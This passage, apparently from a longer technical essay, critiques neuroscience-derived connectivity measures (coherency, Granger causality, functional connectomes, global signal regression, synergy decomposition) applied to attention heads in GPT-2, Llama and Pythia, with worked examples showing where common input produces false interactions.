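Its imaginary part has magnitude $|\sin 2\pi f|$, which reaches its maximum of 1 at a quarter of a cycle per token. The phase lag index is 1 at every frequency between zero and one half, because $x$ always leads. Both measures therefore reach the value for a perfect interaction, even though the heads don't interact. A plain correlation of the two heads at the same token does better here, because the average of $s(t)\,s(t-1)$ is 0.

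The error also occurs when attention is less sharply focused. If the second head split its attention equally between the current and previous tokens, the imaginary part would be $\sin \pi f$, which is still 0.71 at a quarter of a cycle per token.

It doesn't require uncorrelated tokens either, which matters because real activations are correlated along the text. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured the average dot product between a layer's activations at two positions, and found that it decayed more slowly with distance in deeper layers, both in a small model trained on synthetic data and in Google's Gemma 2 9B. Such correlation changes the power of $s$ at each frequency, but the power cancels out of the coherency. It does distort the plain correlation between the heads. If neighbouring values of $s$ had a correlation of 0.8, the two heads would also have a correlation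 of 0.8 at the same token.

Now suppose that a neuron in a later layer reads the output $a(t)$ of an earlier head at the same position:

$$b(t) = g\, a(t)$$

This interaction is real, because raising the head's output by 1 changes the neuron's output by $g$. But the coherency is 1 or −1, depending on the sign of $g$, so its imaginary part and the phase lag index are 0 at every frequency. If the neuron instead passes on positive values and outputs 0 otherwise, and $a$ is normally distributed and independent across positions, the coherence drops to 0.86 but the imaginary part is still 0.

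Interactions at a single position are common in transformers. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads influence the name movers at the last token. A lag-based measure would discard this link, along with whatever a head passes to an MLP block at the same position.

Other real interactions cross positions. The duplicate-token heads write at the second "John", and the S-inhibition heads read the result at the last token, four tokens later in the example sentence. But this distance varies between sentences, and the measures need a consistent phase difference. Suppose the distance is two tokens in half of the segments and six in the other half. At one cycle per eight tokens, the phase differences are 90 and 270 degrees, so the imaginary parts cancel. The measures would miss this interaction even though it always involves a delay.

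### Which assumption fails

The pair of heads violates the assumption that mixing is instantaneous. Physics makes that assumption a good approximation in the brain, but attention heads can read the same content from different distances, so a single source can reach two components at different "times".

The assumption that real interactions take time does not hold for the neuron. *Reconstructing Coherent Networks from Electroencephalography and Magnetoencephalography* defends the assumption by pointing out that even supposedly instantaneous coupling between neural populations has a lag of a few milliseconds or microseconds. But the lag between a head and a neuron at the same token position is exactly zero, so a longer recording would not reveal one.

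The problem with the two heads is what neuroscientists call delayed common drive, where a third region's signal reaches two others at different times. In simulations, *Measuring directed functional connectivity using non-parametric directionality analysis* found that two methods for estimating the direction of influence both reported false connections when they compared only two signals with a delayed common input. Removing the common signal eliminated the false connections, but this requires a recording of it. Transformer analysts can record everything the heads read, which looks like a large advantage. But any two heads with different attention patterns may receive common input at different delays, so the problem should be much more frequent in transformers.

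Real zero-lag coupling also occurs in the brain. *Mechanisms of Zero-Lag Synchronization in Cortical Motifs* (Gollo, Mirasso and colleagues, 2014) compares explanations for how distant cortical areas fire in step despite long conduction delays. The most robust was dynamical relaying, in which a third area exchanges signals with both. Common driving, in which both areas receive the same input, was unreliable, contrary to what many researchers believed. In a transformer, common input can easily produce zero-lag coupling, because two heads that attend to the same token receive its content with equal delay.

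A model of language-model activations therefore needs to allow for both kinds of effect. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) proposes a linear model in which each concept can depend on concepts at earlier tokens and on other concepts at the same token. This seems a better starting point than rejecting everything at zero lag, although transformers are not linear.

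### Layers as time

With depth as the time axis, the direction of influence is known in advance, which is a clear advantage. Within one forward pass, an output can reach only later layers, at the same or later positions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a head therefore cannot use what earlier positions compute only in layers after its own, so it may have to repeat the computation. Two components that repeat a computation in this way will also look coupled.

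Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, analyzed the residual stream as a system that evolves over depth. They recorded the stream before each attention step and each MLP block in the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which gave 64 steps for each of the stream's 4,096 coordinates. Using the last token of each of 1,000 text samples, they correlated each coordinate's value with its value one step later. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth.

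They concluded that the stream has a strong continuity across layers. But the stream is a running sum, and Elhage and colleagues note that information persists in it until another layer deletes it. If an update has $r$ times the variance of the stream and no relation to it, the correlation between the stream before and after is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r}}$$

If an update is unrelated to the stream and has half its variance, the stream before the update still has a correlation of 0.82 with the stream after it. If a coordinate starts with variance 2 and receives 63 independent random updates, each with variance 1, the correlation between successive steps rises from 0.82 to 0.99, although no update depends on any other. High and rising correlations between adjacent layers are therefore weak evidence that one layer uses what another computed. Looking at what each layer adds is more informative. *Do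 Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) does something like this for the Llama 3 models by comparing the size of the stream with the size of the individual sublayers' outputs.

Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each coordinate against its rate of change from step to step. The paths made 10.74 rotations on average, or about one every six steps, compared with roughly zero when they shuffled the layers. But a plot of almost any quantity against its own rate of change tends to circle in one direction, because the quantity increases when the rate is positive and decreases when it is negative. The rotations alone therefore don't show an oscillation or justify measuring phase lags between coordinates. Random updates added one after another would be a better comparison than shuffled layers, because they preserve the carry-over from one step to the next.

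Even with a real oscillation, 64 steps would contain only about ten cycles, and GPT-2 Small has just 24 steps. The statistics also change with depth, which is a more serious problem. Fernando and Guitchounts found that mutual information between successive steps, which includes nonlinear dependence, dropped sharply in the early layers while linear correlations rose. Later layers also needed fewer dimensions to explain the same share of the variance. Each layer has its own weights, so the relation between layers 3 and 4 need not hold between layers 20 and 21. Time-series methods usually average over time and assume that the relation stays the same. An analyst could instead fix two layers and average over many texts, but this would be an ordinary correlation, with all the problems of common input.

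Their interventions are more informative about influence. Fernando and Guitchounts moved the stream to unusual positions at several depths and followed its path from there. The stream ended up closer to its normal path after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23 than after changes at layer 0 or at layer 31, which leaves only one layer to correct the change. This suggests that later layers partly compensate for a disturbance, which the correlations alone could not show.

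### Granger causality and time reversal

Granger causality replaces the question of lag with one about prediction. A signal $x$ Granger-causes $y$ if the past of $x$ improves the prediction of $y$ beyond what $y$'s own past provides. The usual score compares the variance of the prediction errors:

$$F_{x \to y} = \ln \frac{\text{error variance using the past of } y}{\text{error variance using the past of } y \text{ and } x}$$

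Mixing can inflate this score. Two sensors that pick up the same source with different noise can help predict each other, because each provides some information that the other lacks. A remedy is to repeat the analysis on the data in reverse order. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (Winkler, Panknin and colleagues, 2015) defines the net flow as $F_{x \to y} - F_{y \to x}$ and subtracts the net flow in the reversed data from that in the original. As in the method of Nolte, Ziehe and colleagues, a mixture of independent sources has the same lagged correlations in both directions, so reversal doesn't change the net flow and the difference is zero.

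Winkler and colleagues also proved that the difference has the correct sign when a real influence runs in one direction. The proof assumes that the two-variable process is linear, that its statistics stay constant over time, and that the parts of $x$ and $y$ that the past cannot predict are uncorrelated. An influence at the same token violates the third assumption, and the statistics change across layers, which violates the second.

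On the token axis, let $y(t) = s(t-1)$ plus independent noise with variance 1, which keeps the scores finite. The past of $y$ doesn't help predict $y$, so the error variance is 2, and adding the past of $x$ reduces it to 1. The score is therefore $\ln 2 = 0.69$ from $x$ to $y$ and 0 in the other direction. Reversing the text makes $y$ appear to drive $x$ by the same amount, so the net score from $x$ to $y$ changes from 0.69 to −0.69, a difference of 1.39. The false connection passes the test, and this is unavoidable because the two lists have exactly the same statistics as a system in which $x$ really does drive $y$ one token later.

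For the neuron, let $a$ have a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring tokens, with each value depending on earlier ones only through the one just before it. Let $b(t)$ be $a(t)$ plus independent noise with variance 1. Including the past of $a$ reduces the error variance for $b$ from 1.6 to 1.36, so the score from $a$ to $b$ is 0.16, while the score from $b$ to $a$ is 0. The direction is correct, but only because $a$ is less noisy than $b$. The reversed data give the same scores, so the difference is 0 and the test rejects a real interaction.

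| Example | Real interaction? | Same-token correlation | Imaginary coherency at a quarter cycle | Granger score | Difference after time reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads, one token apart | No | 0 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Neuron reading a head | Yes | 0.71 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

Time reversal also has trouble with common drive in physiological signals. Winkler and colleagues simulated pairs of signals with no interaction and found that the test rejected linear mixtures but could not rule out a hidden common cause. Alexandre and Finc (2026), in *Directed Brain–Body Graphs Across Timescales*, ran a larger simulation with 64 runs, including brain waves, breathing and heart rate. When two EEG signals mixed, their method always reported a false connection, and time reversal always removed it. Time reversal was less effective against false connections produced by strong hidden breathing.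 It reduced their rate from 100 to 75 percent when applied only to pairs with connections in both directions. Applying it to every connection reduced the rate to 12 percent, but the share of true connections found fell from 92 to 66 percent.

Alexandre and Finc also ask how strong a hidden common driver must be to produce a given connection. In sleep recordings, a driver no stronger than breathing could have produced about half of the brain–heart connections that appeared whether or not the analysis included breathing. The answer for a transformer is discouraging because the common stream determines everything that two heads output.

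Studies that apply Granger causality to the inside of a language model are hard to find. Some researchers instead use a transformer to estimate Granger causality in outside data, as in *Transformers with Sparse Attention for Granger Causality* (2024). *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) applies it to the sequence of generated tokens, not to the model components that produce them.

The closest match is Mechanistic Validity, a framework for evaluating claims about circuits. Its page *C07 — Granger Causality* treats depth as time and describes a test of whether the activation of head $i$ in one layer helps predict head $j$ in a later layer, beyond what head $j$ in the preceding layer already predicts. The page warns that common input from the residual stream can confound the test, and it reports no results from a trained model. The test also treats head $j$ in one layer as the past of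 head $j$ in the next, although the two have separate weights and share only a number. Renumbering the heads in a layer would leave the model's behaviour unchanged but could change the test's outcome.

The method on a companion page, *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy*, avoids this difficulty by measuring how much information an earlier component $X$ provides about a later component $Y$ beyond everything else that could influence $Y$. But a run of the model on a fixed text is deterministic. If "everything else" includes the embeddings and all the components before $X$, it determines $X$ exactly, so $X$ adds no information and the measure is zero for every pair. If the analyst leaves some of these out, common input can affect the measure again, and the result depends on which ones are left out. Mechanistic Validity recommends such methods only as a quick way to find candidates that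 an intervention must then confirm, and this seems to be the most they can be used for.

### Heads in the same layer as a control

The architecture provides a better check. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none can affect another within one run, at the same position or any other. Any coupling between them must come from elsewhere, usually common input. In the two-head example, this alone would show that an imaginary coherency of 1 is a false sign of interaction.

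GPT-2 Small has 66 pairs of heads in each of its 12 layers, or 792 same-layer pairs, which cannot interact. The other 9,504 pairs span two layers and could interact. An analyst with a new measure of interaction can test it first on the same-layer pairs, where every detection is false. If the measure detected an interaction in 8 percent of the same-layer pairs and 10 percent of the cross-layer pairs, mixing alone could account for about 760 of the 950 cross-layer detections.

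Brain researchers have no comparable set of pairs that cannot interact, so they often create such pairs by combining signals from different recordings. Alexandre and Finc paired the EEG from one night with the heartbeat from another and still found 4 percent of the possible brain–heart connections, compared with 34 percent in the real recordings. This method estimates how often connections appear by chance, but not how often common drive produces them, because mismatching the recordings removes the common drive along with the interaction. Comparing heads in the same layer removes the interaction but keeps the common drive.

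The 8 percent false detection rate from same-layer pairs is only a rough guide to pairs in different layers. Heads in one layer read the same vector, and this common input can be very strong, as Li and colleagues report. Heads in distant layers read vectors that have less in common, so the same-layer rate probably overstates the false detections between them. The rate should fit adjacent layers best, because most of the residual stream carries over from one to the next. The control doesn't extend to the MLP block of the same layer in GPT-2, because that block runs after the heads and reads their output.

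### When the model reads its own output

The control applies to a single run over a fixed text. When a model generates text, it adds each output token to the input and runs again for the next position. Head 9.6 can influence a token that head 9.9 then reads at the next position. Two heads in the same layer can therefore interact, with a delay of at least one token.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) records the sequence of activations from every head while the model generates text, then scores each pair of heads by comparing their sequences. A score for two heads in the same layer could reflect feedback through the generated tokens, shared input, or both.

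The recorded activations can't distinguish between these explanations. If the experimenter feeds the finished text back to the model as a fixed prompt, every head produces the same activations as before, apart from rounding errors. But the tokens no longer depend on what the heads do, so there is no feedback. Any measure that uses only the activations will therefore return the same value with and without the interaction.

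To tell them apart, an experimenter can change the output of head 9.6 during generation and check whether head 9.9 changes at later positions. The experimenter then repeats the run while forcing the model to keep the original tokens. Head 9.9 cannot change when the tokens are fixed, so any change in the first run must have come through the text.

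## Attention-head connectomes in Llama, GPT-2 and Pythia

A simpler approach drops the time axis and correlates components over a large body of text. It comes from brain research on people at rest, which uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to track blood oxygen throughout the brain. Li and colleagues apply the approach to every attention head in a model at once. They build one map from the model's weights and another from its activity, and call each a connectome, the neuroscientists' word for a map of all the connections in a brain. The method comes with a correction for common input that fMRI researchers have argued about since 2009.

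### Connections from weights and from activity

Structural connectivity measures how strongly the weights could carry a signal from head A to a later head B. Whatever A writes can enter B's queries or keys, which determine where B attends, or its values, which determine what it moves. Li and colleagues treat the stream as a row vector, so the matrices apply from left to right, and they compute one strength for each route:

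$$\mathrm{SC}_Q = \|W_{OV}^A W_{QK}^B\|_F, \quad \mathrm{SC}_K = \|W_{OV}^A (W_{QK}^B)^\top\|_F, \quad \mathrm{SC}_V = \|W_{OV}^A W_{OV}^B\|_F$$

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The total, which is the sum of the three strengths, measures how much of A's possible output B could read, whether or not B reads it on any actual text. Li and colleagues don't divide by the size of the two matrices, so a head with large weights has strong connections to everything.

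Functional connectivity is computed from the heads' activity when the model runs. If head $i$ adds the vector $o_i(t)$ to the residual stream at token $t$, its activity is the length of that vector, $x_i(t) = \|o_i(t)\|$. The raw connectivity of two heads is the correlation of their activities over all tokens.

Measuring a head's activity only by the length of its output ignores the output's direction, which could hide a real interaction. When the S-inhibition heads shift a name mover from "John" to "Mary", the length of its output may stay about the same, so its measured activity would hardly change.

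The partial version is meant to remove common input. It takes the length of the residual stream, $r(t)$, subtracts from each head's activity whatever a straight-line fit on $r$ predicts, and correlates what remains. In terms of ordinary correlations, this is

$$\rho_{ij \cdot r} = \frac{\rho_{ij} - \rho_{ir}\,\rho_{jr}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ir}^2)(1-\rho_{jr}^2)}}$$

Li and colleagues write the regressor as the length of $R^{(0)}$ without defining the superscript. If it means layer zero, $r$ is the length of the embedding, before any head has written to the stream. Either way, they use the same series of numbers for every head in the model. They use the partial version as their main measure.

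### Llama heads that share matrices

The first test uses Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. Its grouped-query attention divides the heads in each layer into eight groups of four. The heads in a group share the same key and value matrices, but each has its own query and output matrices. Before collecting any data from the model, Li and colleagues predicted that heads in the same group would have stronger connections than heads in different groups.

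They ran about 49,000 tokens of text through the model. Among heads in the same layer, the average size of the partial correlation was 0.360 within groups and 0.176 between groups. None of 10,000 random reassignments of heads to groups produced a difference as large.

They also divided the heads into communities with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for sets of nodes that are more strongly connected to each other than their overall connectedness would predict. On average, 79.5 percent of a group's heads fell into the same community, compared with 68.5 percent when they shuffled heads within layers. The groups also appear in the weights, but Li and colleagues note that this is true by construction for keys and values.

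This is good evidence that the measure can detect a known feature of the architecture, but not that the heads interact. The heads in a group are in the same layer, so they can't affect each other within a run. They also apply the same key and value matrices to the same stream, so they share about as much input as two separate heads can.

The figure of 0.176 is for heads in different groups of one layer, which can't interact either, so it should be close to zero if the correction had removed the common input. Each layer has 48 pairs within groups and 448 between them, so the average over all these non-interacting pairs is about 0.19. Independent signals would average about 0.004 over this many independent tokens. Correlation along the text would raise that figure, but probably not close to 0.19. Li and colleagues also report strong same-layer coupling in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M.

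### Why one number can't stand for the stream

A short calculation, not taken from their paper, shows why so much coupling remains. Suppose the squared length of the stream is the sum of $k$ independent parts, one for each direction, and each part has variance 1. Two heads both respond to the first part, each with independent noise of variance 0.25. Their correlation is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, all of it from common input. Regressing out the squared length changes this to

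$$\frac{0.8 - 0.8/k}{1 - 0.8/k}$$

The correction works perfectly with a single direction, where the result is zero, but soon stops working as more directions are added. The table also includes two heads that respond to different parts, so they have nothing in common.

| Directions in the stream | Same part: before | Same part: after | Different parts: before | Different parts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
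| 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.01 |

The residual streams of GPT-2 Small and Llama have far more directions than this. The correction would work better than it does in the table if a few directions accounted for most of the variation in length, but only for heads that respond to those directions.

The obvious improvement is to regress out many directions instead of one number. Regressing out the whole stream that head B reads would over-correct, though, because it would remove head A's influence along with the common input.

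### Recovering the indirect-object heads

The second test asks whether the communities match the seven classes of heads in the indirect-object circuit. Li and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100,000 tokens of general text instead of the sentences about Mary and John, then compared the communities with the classes for the 26 heads in the circuit. They used two scores. Normalized mutual information is

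$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{2\, I(C; Y)}{H(C) + H(Y)}$$

where $C$ is a head's community, $Y$ is its class, $I$ is the information that one provides about the other and $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of each. It is 0 if the community reveals nothing about the class and 1 if the two match exactly. Purity is the share of the 26 heads that lie in the main community of their class.

The raw correlations gave an NMI of 0.41 and the partial correlations 0.37, compared with 0.05 for the same architecture with random weights. Shuffling the class labels among the 26 heads gave an average of about 0.17, which is a fairer baseline because it uses the trained model's own communities. Both results are well above it (p = 0.0003 and 0.002 under the shuffle). The correction barely changed the score, which fits the calculation above, in which one regressor removes little.

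But the classes also lie at different depths, from the duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3 to the three kinds of name mover in layers 9 to 11. Grouping heads by layer number alone would therefore recover part of the classification. The last two rows of this table are new calculations from the published list of heads.

| Grouping of the 26 heads | NMI | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlations | 0.41 | 0.85 |
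| Partial correlations | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Random weights | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled class labels (average) | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Layers 0–5 and 6–11 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Layers 0–3, 4–7 and 8–11 | 0.57 | 0.88 |

Splitting the heads by layer into two halves matches the classes slightly better than grouping them by activity, and splitting them into thirds does better still. The Louvain communities may simply be bands of layers, though this doesn't prove it. Strong coupling within a layer would push its heads into the same community, and a shuffle that ignores layers can't rule this out.

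Shuffling the labels only within each layer would be a fairer test. Only layers 9, 10 and 11 contain heads of more than one class, which leaves 540 distinct label assignments. That is enough to test whether the communities separate name movers from backup and negative name movers in the same layer.

Li and colleagues propose the communities as candidates for activation patching and do not claim to have found interactions. They write that functional connectivity "cannot distinguish direct interactions from shared upstream influences". This caveat answers the objection about common input but not the one about depth, because a method for suggesting candidate circuits should do better than the layer numbers, and on this circuit theirs has not.

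### How well the weights predict the activity

If functional connectivity reflected direct interactions, pairs of heads with strong paths through the weights would tend to have strongly correlated activity. Li and colleagues test this by correlating structural and functional connectivity across all pairs of heads in different layers. This excludes same-layer pairs, which have the strongest common input.

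In Llama, the correlation between the two was 0.075 overall. It was 0.173 in the first third of the layers, 0.104 in the middle third and 0.011 in the last. In GPT-2 Small it was 0.20 in both the middle and late layers, and in Pythia-160M it was 0.40 in the early layers and −0.07 in the late ones. Over all layers, both models had correlations close to zero. Based on the squared correlations, the weights account for at most 16 percent of the variation, and under 1 percent for Llama as a whole.

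Li and colleagues suggest that activity in Llama's early layers follows the weights more closely. Distance between layers could produce the same pattern, because heads in adjacent layers share more input than distant heads do. If paths through the weights also tend to be stronger between adjacent layers, activity and weights will correlate even if no head uses those paths. Comparing only pairs of heads that span the same two layers would rule out this explanation.

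GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have the same number of layers, heads and stream dimensions, so their different profiles show that these sizes don't determine the connectome. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models learned. Training is probably the main reason, but the models also encode token positions differently, an architectural difference that affects where heads attend.

### The dispute over the global signal

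Li and colleagues compare their correction to global signal regression, a standard step in fMRI. The global signal is the average signal across all voxels, the small cubes that make up a brain scan. Breathing, heartbeat and head movement change the signal throughout the brain, so researchers subtract the part of each voxel's signal that the global signal predicts.

A 2005 study that used global signal regression reported that the resting brain contains two large networks whose activity moves in opposite directions. As Murphy and Fox (2017) recount in *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity*, each of them published a paper in 2009 on whether the regression had created these negative correlations. Both papers accepted the mathematics, but Murphy advised against the step and Fox found it useful.

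The mathematics is short. Let $s_i$ be the signal of voxel $i$, with its mean removed, and let $g$ be the average of all $N$ signals. The regression leaves $e_i = s_i - \beta_i g$, where $\beta_i$ is the slope of the fit. Because $g$ is the average of the signals, the slopes average exactly 1, and therefore

$$\sum_i e_i = N g - g \sum_i \beta_i = 0$$

The remaining signals sum to zero at every moment, so any voxel's covariances with all voxels, including itself, also sum to zero. Its covariance with itself is positive, so some of the others must be negative. For three independent signals of equal variance, every pairwise correlation changes from 0 to −0.5.

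The regression also makes groups hard to compare. Gotts, Saad and colleagues (2013), in *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons*, describe a simulation with three patches of voxels. In group A, voxels correlated at 0.5 within each patch and not at all between patches. Group B was the same, except that patches 1 and 2 also correlated at 0.5 with each other. After the regression, the groups differed everywhere. The following values are a new calculation for large patches of equal size.

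| Correlation | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within patch 1 or 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Within patch 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Between patches 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.17 |
| Between patch 3 and the others | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.27 |

Gotts and colleagues then compared scans of 31 people with autism and 29 without. Global signal regression reversed the direction of the group differences compared with other ways of cleaning the data. It also changed which connections ranked as strongest, so it did more than lower all the values.

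The case for the regression is also serious. Murphy and Fox list several reported benefits, including a closer match to the brain's anatomy and the removal of signals from movement and breathing. They conclude that no single way of processing the data is right, and that the choice depends on what the researcher wants to predict. Xifra-Porxas, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Global signal regression reduces connectivity patterns related to physiological signals*, recorded fMRI, EEG, heartbeat and breathing together in 11 people. Heartbeat and breathing explained more of the global signal than brain rhythms did. The regression reduced the connectivity due to heartbeat and breathing while preserving the patterns related to two of the EEG rhythms. Janes, Korponay and colleagues (2026), in *A non-neuronal fMRI signal*, likewise connect a major component of the global signal to the cardiovascular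 system. The dispute continues, but the recent evidence seems to favour the view that much of what the regression removes is not brain activity.

This defence doesn't carry over to transformers, because they have no counterpart to a heartbeat. Everything in the residual stream is either the embedding or the output of some component. The stream's length at a later layer includes what earlier heads wrote, so regressing it out can remove their influence. Using the length of the embedding instead avoids this problem but misses all the common input that earlier layers have added.

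The problem of negative correlations applies only partly here, because the length of the stream is not the average of the heads' activities, so the heads' correlations don't have to cancel. But the regression can still create negative correlations, as it did for the heads with nothing in common in the earlier table. To avoid this artifact, Li and colleagues set negative values to zero before looking for communities. However, they use absolute values when comparing Llama's groups, so a false negative correlation counts as a connection in that comparison.

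### Controls that remove too much or too little

Modularity, the score that the Louvain algorithm maximizes, was 0.176 for trained GPT-2 Small and 0.008 for a random version, so the architecture, the text and the analysis alone don't explain the trained model's communities. But this comparison doesn't rule out common input, because its effects also depend on training. Heads 9.6 and 9.9, which cannot interact, should correlate only in the trained model, where both have learned to copy names.

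Li and colleagues also define a phase-shuffling control, but report no result from it. The control takes the Fourier transform of each head's activity along the text, replaces the phases with random ones, and transforms back. This preserves how strongly the activity varies at each frequency, which matters because slowly varying signals often correlate by chance. But the new phases are drawn separately for each head, which destroys every relation between heads, including those due to common input. A correlation that exceeds the shuffled values is therefore evidence only that the two heads are not independent, which was already known for heads that read the same residual stream.

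Randomizing each head's phases independently removes the correlation due to both common input and interaction. Adding the same random phase to both heads at each frequency preserves their phase difference and leaves their correlation unchanged, so neither shuffle separates interaction from common input.

A suitable control would preserve the common input and remove only head A's effect on head B. The test for a direct interaction can serve as this control. The analyst replaces only A's term in the sum that B reads with A's output on an unrelated text, then correlates B's new activity with A's original activity. Any remaining correlation cannot come from A's direct effect on B.

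An invented example shows the difference. Let $c$ be the input that both heads share, and let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be parts of the stream that only one of them responds to. All three are independent with variance 1, and

$$A = c + e_A, \qquad B = c + gA + e_B$$

| Direct effect | Measured correlation | Phases shuffled separately | Only A's term replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($g = 0$) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
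| Present ($g = 0.5$) | 0.76 | 0 | 0.45 |

With shuffled phases as the baseline, both cases look like interactions. With A's term replaced, only the second does.

This control is a form of path patching, so the analyst has to perform the intervention that the correlations were supposed to guide. It takes a moderate amount of compute for a small model, because one modified run per source head gives the new activity of all later heads. Heads in the last layer need no run, which leaves 132 runs for GPT-2 Small and 992 for Llama 3.1 8B.

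### Other graphs of neurons and heads

Several other recent studies build graphs from activity without controlling for common input. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) correlate the coordinates of the hidden state at one layer, which they call neurons. A small network given the correlations on a text explained 91 percent of the variance in how well GPT-2 predicted that text, compared with about 40 percent when given the activations themselves. In five Qwen2.5 models, zeroing the 1 percent of a middle layer's coordinates with the strongest overall correlations cut accuracy on a general-knowledge test by 45 to 70 percent, while zeroing a random 1 percent cut it by less than 1 percent.

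This is strong evidence that those coordinates matter. But every later component can read each coordinate, so the damage doesn't show that the coordinates influence one another. The coordinates are also somewhat arbitrary in models like Qwen2.5. Rotating the stream's axes and adjusting the weights to match would alter the whole graph without changing the model's behaviour.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, connect heads whose queries vary together across questions. They score each pair of heads by canonical correlation, which finds the combinations of the two heads' coordinates that correlate most strongly, and keep the top quarter of pairs as links. They then measure how "small-world" the graph is, meaning how well it combines tight local clusters with short paths between distant nodes. On one set of reasoning questions, the small-world index rose from 0.46 to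 1.19 over the training of Pythia-6.9B while the model's error fell.

Huang and colleagues compare the network with random rewirings that keep the number of links per head. These rewirings don't preserve the effects of common input. Heads in one layer compute their queries from the same vector, so they could form tight clusters without interacting. Canonical correlation also tends to be high by chance when there are many coordinates and few examples. For two heads with 128 coordinates each and 400 questions, a standard formula gives a top canonical correlation of about 0.93 even when the activations are independent. Huang and colleagues reduce the number of coordinates first, so the size of this effect depends on how many they keep.

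Independent component analysis seems better suited to the problem, because it assumes that the recordings are linear mixtures of independent sources and tries to separate those sources. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, apply it to the outputs of MLP blocks. They call the set of output coordinates that vary with a source a functional network. Disabling ten of these networks in GPT-2, less than 2 percent of the coordinates, cut accuracy at classifying news articles from 86 to 56 percent, while disabling a random 15 percent of coordinates left it at 85 percent. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) uses the same kind of analysis to decide which parts of a model to keep. However, a functional network only describes which coordinates share an input,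 and the method doesn't test whether any of them affects another.

A later study by some of the same researchers finds strong correlation between networks that cannot interact. To test whether one model derives from another, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, extract 64 networks from each model, run the same texts through both, and correlate the networks' activity. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the best-matching pair of networks had an average correlation of 0.95. Because the two models run separately, this correlation comes entirely from the shared text and the weights that one inherited from the other.

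## Synergy and redundancy between attention heads

A correlation combines everything two heads have in common into one number. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, splits the information that two sources provide about a target into parts. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. If common input always appeared as redundancy and interaction as synergy, an analyst could separate them without intervening on the model. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues measured redundancy and synergy for the heads of several language models and concluded that the middle layers form a "synergistic core".

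### How the decomposition works

Let $A$ and $B$ be independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and let the target $Y$ be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Knowing $A$ or $B$ alone doesn't help predict $Y$, but knowing both determines it. The two sources, $A$ and $B$, therefore provide one bit of information about $Y$, all of it synergistic. If $A$, $B$ and $Y$ are instead three copies of the same coin flip, either source provides the whole bit, so all of it is redundant.

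In general, the redundancy $R$, the two unique parts $U_A$ and $U_B$, and the synergy $S$ must satisfy

$$I(A;Y) = R + U_A, \qquad I(B;Y) = R + U_B$$

$$I(A,B;Y) = R + U_A + U_B + S$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. There are only three equations for four unknowns. If no part can be negative, the equations settle the two examples above, but most cases need a separate definition of redundancy. A common choice is the minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets $R$ to the smaller of $I(A;Y)$ and $I(B;Y)$. The synergy is then whatever both sources provide beyond the more informative one.

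The choice of definition changes the measured synergy even for simple functions. Suppose $Y$ is 1 only when two coin flips are both 1. Together the flips provide 0.81 bits about $Y$, and each alone provides 0.31, so the MMI synergy is 0.50 bits. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) works through the same function but defines synergy as the most a signal could reveal about $Y$ without revealing anything about either flip on its own. Under that definition, the synergy is 0.31 bits.

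For signals that change over time, the sources can be two heads at one moment and the target the same two heads a moment later. *Greater than the parts* (2021) points out that ordinary decomposition treats that later state as a single entity. It therefore can't show which head carries the information afterwards. Integrated information decomposition, introduced in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021), also splits the target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Four kinds of source information and four kinds of target information make 16 combinations, called atoms. For example, one atom contains information that was unique to one head and is redundant a token later. Transfer entropy, an information-based counterpart of Granger causality, is a sum of several atoms (*DIPHINE*, 2026).

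### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues took their method from *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, which associates redundancy with sensory and motor processing and synergy with complex cognition. They gave Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 60 prompts in six categories, from grammar correction to writing dialogues that show empathy. Each model generated 100 tokens per prompt. At each token, the researchers recorded the length of every head's output vector before the output matrix maps it into the residual stream. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they used experts instead of heads. Experts are alternative MLP blocks, only some of which run for each token.

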